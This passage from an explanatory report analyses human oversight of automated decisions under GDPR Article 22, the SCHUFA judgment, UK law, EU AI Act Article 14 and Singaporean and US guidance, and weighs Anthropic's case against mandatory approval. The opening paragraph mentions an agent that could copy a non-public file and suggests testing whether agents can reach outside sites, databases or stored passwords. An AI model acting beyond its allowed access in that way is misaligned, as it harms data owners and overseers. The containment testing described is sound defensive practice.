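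The remaining disagreement is about whether the work is reversible and contained. The Medicare agent's job was only research, but it had access to the live internet, and copying a non-public file can't be undone. A company can test containment before relying on it by running a program in the agent's environment that tries to reach an outside website, a live database and any stored passwords. If any attempt succeeds, the company should close that route before leaving an agent there overnight.

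## What law and official guidance count as human involvement

Containment limits the damage an agent can do to computer systems and data, but it doesn't protect someone whose loan application the agent wrongly refuses. Some laws that protect people in that position depend on whether a person took part in the particular decision, while others depend on whether people can oversee the system that makes the decisions. A company can therefore comply with one kind of law and still break the other.

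Suppose a bank's scoring system recommends refusing 1,000 loan applications a day. For each one, a clerk sees a name, a score and the word "refuse", and confirms the refusal in about five seconds. The share of items with no human involvement is zero under the definition used so far, because a person has seen every one, but the law applies a stricter test.

### Five seconds under Article 22

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, restricts decisions "based solely on automated processing" that have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. The regulation's preamble gives the automatic refusal of an online credit application as an example.

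In their guidelines, European data protection authorities interpret "solely" more strictly than a literal reading, which would let the bank escape the rule by employing the clerk. LOTI and Shoosmiths' *Humans in the lead* (2026) explains that, under these guidelines, human involvement has to be meaningful and not a token gesture. The clerk's five-second review would almost certainly fail, since the screen shows nothing that could give the clerk a reason to disagree.

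The refusals aren't necessarily illegal. Article 22 permits solely automated decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by EU or national law, or based on the person's explicit consent. A bank that relies on the contract or on consent must let applicants obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. It must also be able to explain the decision. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) describes a 2025 ruling by the EU's Court of Justice that companies must explain the procedure and principles they actually applied. A company that considers these a trade secret must take that claim to a regulator or court rather than refuse to answer.

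In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000, partly for breaking the rule and partly for not telling drivers enough about its automated decisions. According to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, Uber's software suspended drivers suspected of fraud or with low customer ratings, and permanently deactivated those whose ratings stayed low. The case covers incidents between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has appealed. The authority's deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said the decisions "should first have been reviewed by a human", according to Xinhua's *Uber fined 825 mln euros over automated driver deactivations* (2026).

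### A credit score as a decision

Many banks buy credit scores from an outside agency, which can then claim that the bank makes the decision. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, made that argument in the dispute that led to the CJEU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. A lender had refused a woman a loan after receiving negative information from SCHUFA. The agency told her the score and roughly how it calculates scores, but kept the factors and their weights secret.

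The Court of Justice held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that a low score led the bank to refuse a loan "in almost all cases". If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the agency would have no duty to explain the score, and the bank couldn't explain it because it doesn't know how the agency calculated it.

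Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* infers that human involvement at the bank made no difference, because staff followed the score in almost every case. This holds for the agency's score, but the Court didn't examine what the bank's employees did, so it didn't settle whether a signature like the clerk's could keep the bank's own decision from being solely automated. The guidelines on token involvement remain the better test of that.

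The SCHUFA test also measures the score's influence on the decision, regardless of how carefully the clerk reviews it. If the clerk spent ten minutes on each application and still agreed with 990 of the 1,000 recommendations, low scores would almost always lead to refusal despite the thorough review. An assessor should therefore use the agreement rate to judge how much the score matters, and the time and information the clerk had to judge whether anyone reviewed it.

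### Meaningful involvement in the United Kingdom

UK law now defines a decision as solely automated if there is "no meaningful human involvement" in taking it. The definition comes from section 80 of the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025*, which replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with four new articles, in effect since 5 February 2026. Anyone assessing whether human involvement is meaningful must consider, among other things, how far the decision relied on profiling, the automated evaluation of someone's characteristics. Ministers can also specify, with Parliament's approval, what does or doesn't count as meaningful.

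The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, proposes more detailed criteria in the draft guidance *What does the UK GDPR say about ADM?* (2026). The person involved should:

- review the decision at a point where this can affect the outcome;
- be able to influence the outcome;
- have the discretion and authority to change it;
- have enough training to understand the system's logic, limits and risks;
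- consider the data and factors behind the decision.

The clerk may have the authority to change a refusal but fails at least the last criterion, because the screen doesn't show the data. In one example that the ICO counts as meaningful human involvement, an automated clocking-in system flags an employee as repeatedly late, and a manager reviews the attendance data before deciding to issue a warning.

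The criteria apply to every decision, and the involvement must come before the decision takes effect. Designing the system or typing in the data doesn't count. Spot checks aren't enough, because the decisions nobody checks have no human involvement. If the imaginary insurer's audits take place after customers hear the result, its decisions on the 9,500 of 10,000 daily claims that aren't exceptions would be solely automated, however many hours it spends on upkeep.

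This guidance isn't final. The consultation closed in May, and the ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) still described its guidance on automated decisions as forthcoming in mid-November.

Failing the test has milder consequences in the UK than in the EU. Erskine-Fox's *Automated decision-making in a post-DUAA world* describes the change in UK law as a move from "ban-with-exceptions" to "allow-with-safeguards". The bank can usually refuse loans automatically if it informs applicants and lets them make representations, obtain human intervention and contest the result. Stricter limits apply to sensitive data, such as information about health or ethnicity.

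| Test | What matters | Result for the clerk's five seconds | Consequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 22 | Whether human involvement is meaningful | Almost certainly not | The bank needs one of the exceptions |
| EU, SCHUFA judgment | Whether the bank draws strongly on an outside score | The clerk makes no difference if low scores nearly always lead to refusal | The agency's scoring also needs an exception |
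| UK, Article 22A | Whether there is meaningful human involvement | No, under the ICO's draft | The bank may usually continue, with safeguards |

The UK approach gives companies less reason to pretend that a person makes their decisions. Confirming 1,000 refusals a day at five seconds each takes the clerk about 1.4 hours, while properly reviewing each one for ten minutes would take 167 hours. If the bank instead admits that the decisions are automated, and 5% of the refused applicants ask for a person to review theirs, the reviews take about eight hours. In the EU, a bank without an exception must either spend the 167 hours or hope that a regulator accepts the clerk's confirmations as human involvement. But the UK approach does little for applicants who don't know they could have won an appeal.

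EU law may move in the same direction. The European Commission has proposed rewriting Article 22 to set out when automated decisions are permitted. The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says a company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the decision. European data protection authorities want to keep the prohibition in principle. The member states agreed their negotiating position on 21 October, according to the Council of the EU's *Digital rulebook* (2026), but they must still negotiate with the European Parliament.

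### Article 14: whether people can oversee the system

Article 14 of the EU AI Act concerns the design of a system and the people who oversee it, and mostly doesn't require anyone to look at each decision. The overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and notice when it behaves abnormally;
- stay aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- disregard, override or reverse the output, or decide not to use the system;
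- interrupt the system and bring it to a safe stop.

These abilities must be proportionate to the risk and to the system's autonomy. The provider must design the system to allow them, and the organisation using it must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

The bank could meet much of Article 14 by buying a system that shows the applicant's file and the reasons for the score, and by training the clerk to override the score. But if the clerk still confirms every refusal in five seconds, the decisions remain solely automated under Article 22. Conversely, loan officers could give each applicant a meaningful review by reading every file carefully, but the bank's oversight of the system would be poor if nobody compared the results. A faulty update could then lower the scores of everyone in one postcode without anyone noticing.

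Article 14 covers only "high-risk" systems. These include systems that assess people's creditworthiness, so the bank's would qualify. Others are used in areas such as employment, education, critical infrastructure and law enforcement, or as safety components of regulated products. A coding agent usually isn't covered, even if it runs unattended, because the category depends on a system's purpose rather than its autonomy.

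These duties also do not apply yet. A regulation published in July 2026 postponed them, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* reports that the duties for high-risk uses such as employment, originally due in August 2026, now start on 2 December 2027, and those for safety components start on 2 August 2028. A bank that cites Article 14 today is therefore describing its preparations, though it must already comply with Article 22.

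Even when the duties apply, requiring overseers to have certain abilities doesn't guarantee that they will use them. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* argues that governance frameworks specify what overseers must be able to do but give little attention to whether they can realistically do it at each decision.

### Guidance in Singapore and the United States

Singapore's Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI, published in January 2026, is voluntary official guidance written specifically for agents. It recommends limiting an agent's tools and access from the start, and defining the checkpoints at which a person must approve an action. It also warns that people may trust an agent too much because it has been reliable in the past. The framework combines approval of particular actions with oversight of the whole system, and lets each organisation decide where approval is worthwhile.

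American rules are more scattered. In April 2025 the White House budget office told federal agencies to ensure human oversight of "high-impact" AI in their own work, but the memo wasn't written for agents and placed no duty on private companies. California's rules on automated decisions apply to businesses from 1 January 2027, according to Rijo. They count a person as involved only if that person can interpret the output, reviews it together with other relevant information, and has authority to change the decision. The clerk would not count as involved, because there is no other information to review. But many bank loans may fall outside these rules, because California's privacy law exempts data covered by a federal law on financial privacy.

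A company can't avoid such duties by saying that an agent acted on its own. The ICO has asked for evidence on how organisations control agents, and its director of technology regulation, Richard Nevinson, has said that agents' autonomy "is not an excuse for poor compliance" (quoted in Heaton, 2026, *The ICO is asking how businesses control AI agents. Can you answer?*).

### The dispute over required approval

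Anthropic argued in its February 2026 study that it was too early for rules to prescribe how people must oversee agents. It said that requiring people to approve every action would "create friction without necessarily producing safety benefits". It cited the shift among experienced Claude Code users from approving actions to interrupting, and concluded that rules should focus on whether people are in a position to monitor and intervene effectively.

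The later experiments on approval fatigue support the first part of this argument. The second part is weaker, because what experienced users choose to do isn't necessarily safe. Anthropic also acknowledges that software is unusually easy to supervise, since people can test and compare the results before release. In other fields, checking an agent's work may take as much expertise as doing it. A regulator would also find it hard to verify that someone is "in a position to intervene", as the example of the employee with an unused stop button showed.

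The best argument for a fixed requirement concerns the person affected. A developer who dislikes what a coding agent is doing can interrupt it, but a loan applicant can't interrupt the bank's software. An employee who monitors the bank's refusal rate won't notice one wrong refusal among 1,000 either. *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* connects the EU's rule with human dignity, because the rule protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. On this view, the applicant has a claim to have a person consider their case, even if the bank's software makes fewer mistakes than its staff.

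Accountability is another reason. If a named employee has to approve a refusal before it takes effect, the applicant and the regulator know whom to ask for an explanation, and the bank has a record they can check. The requirement can also help by slowing the system down. If an employee must spend ten minutes on each application, a faulty update can't refuse thousands of people in a minute.

The bank may meet a requirement for approval by hiring the clerk. Applicants would then have no more protection than before, and the bank could blame someone who never had a real chance to catch the mistake. How well the requirement protects applicants therefore depends on its conditions. The ICO's draft criteria are a reasonable start, but they don't limit how many decisions one person may review in a day. At ten minutes each, a reviewer could check about 42 refusals in a seven-hour day, so the bank would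 need 24 reviewers to check its 1,000 refusals in a day.

Both sides have interests in the outcome. Anthropic has a commercial interest in fewer interruptions. The data protection authorities that want to keep the prohibition enforce it, and would lose some of their power without it. Professionals who give the approvals stand to lose paid work, and a company might welcome a rule that it could satisfy cheaply with a signature.

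The two positions are closer than they sound, because one is mostly about an agent's individual actions and the other about the decision they lead to. An agent processing a loan application might make forty tool calls, such as looking up the applicant's income and existing debts, before it reaches one decision. Requiring approval for all forty would produce the friction that Anthropic describes. Article 22 concerns only the final decision, and a reviewer with only that to judge can reasonably spend ten minutes on it.

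Anthropic goes too far, though, when it advises against requiring "particular forms of involvement" in general, since its evidence about how people supervise agents comes mostly from coding. The case for requiring a person's judgement before a decision takes effect is much stronger when the decision is to refuse credit, benefits or medical treatment. The requirement could later be relaxed. Utah's acne pilot shows that a regulator can start by requiring human approval of every decision and loosen this as evidence accumulates, although the evidence would have to include how the system treats the people it refuses.
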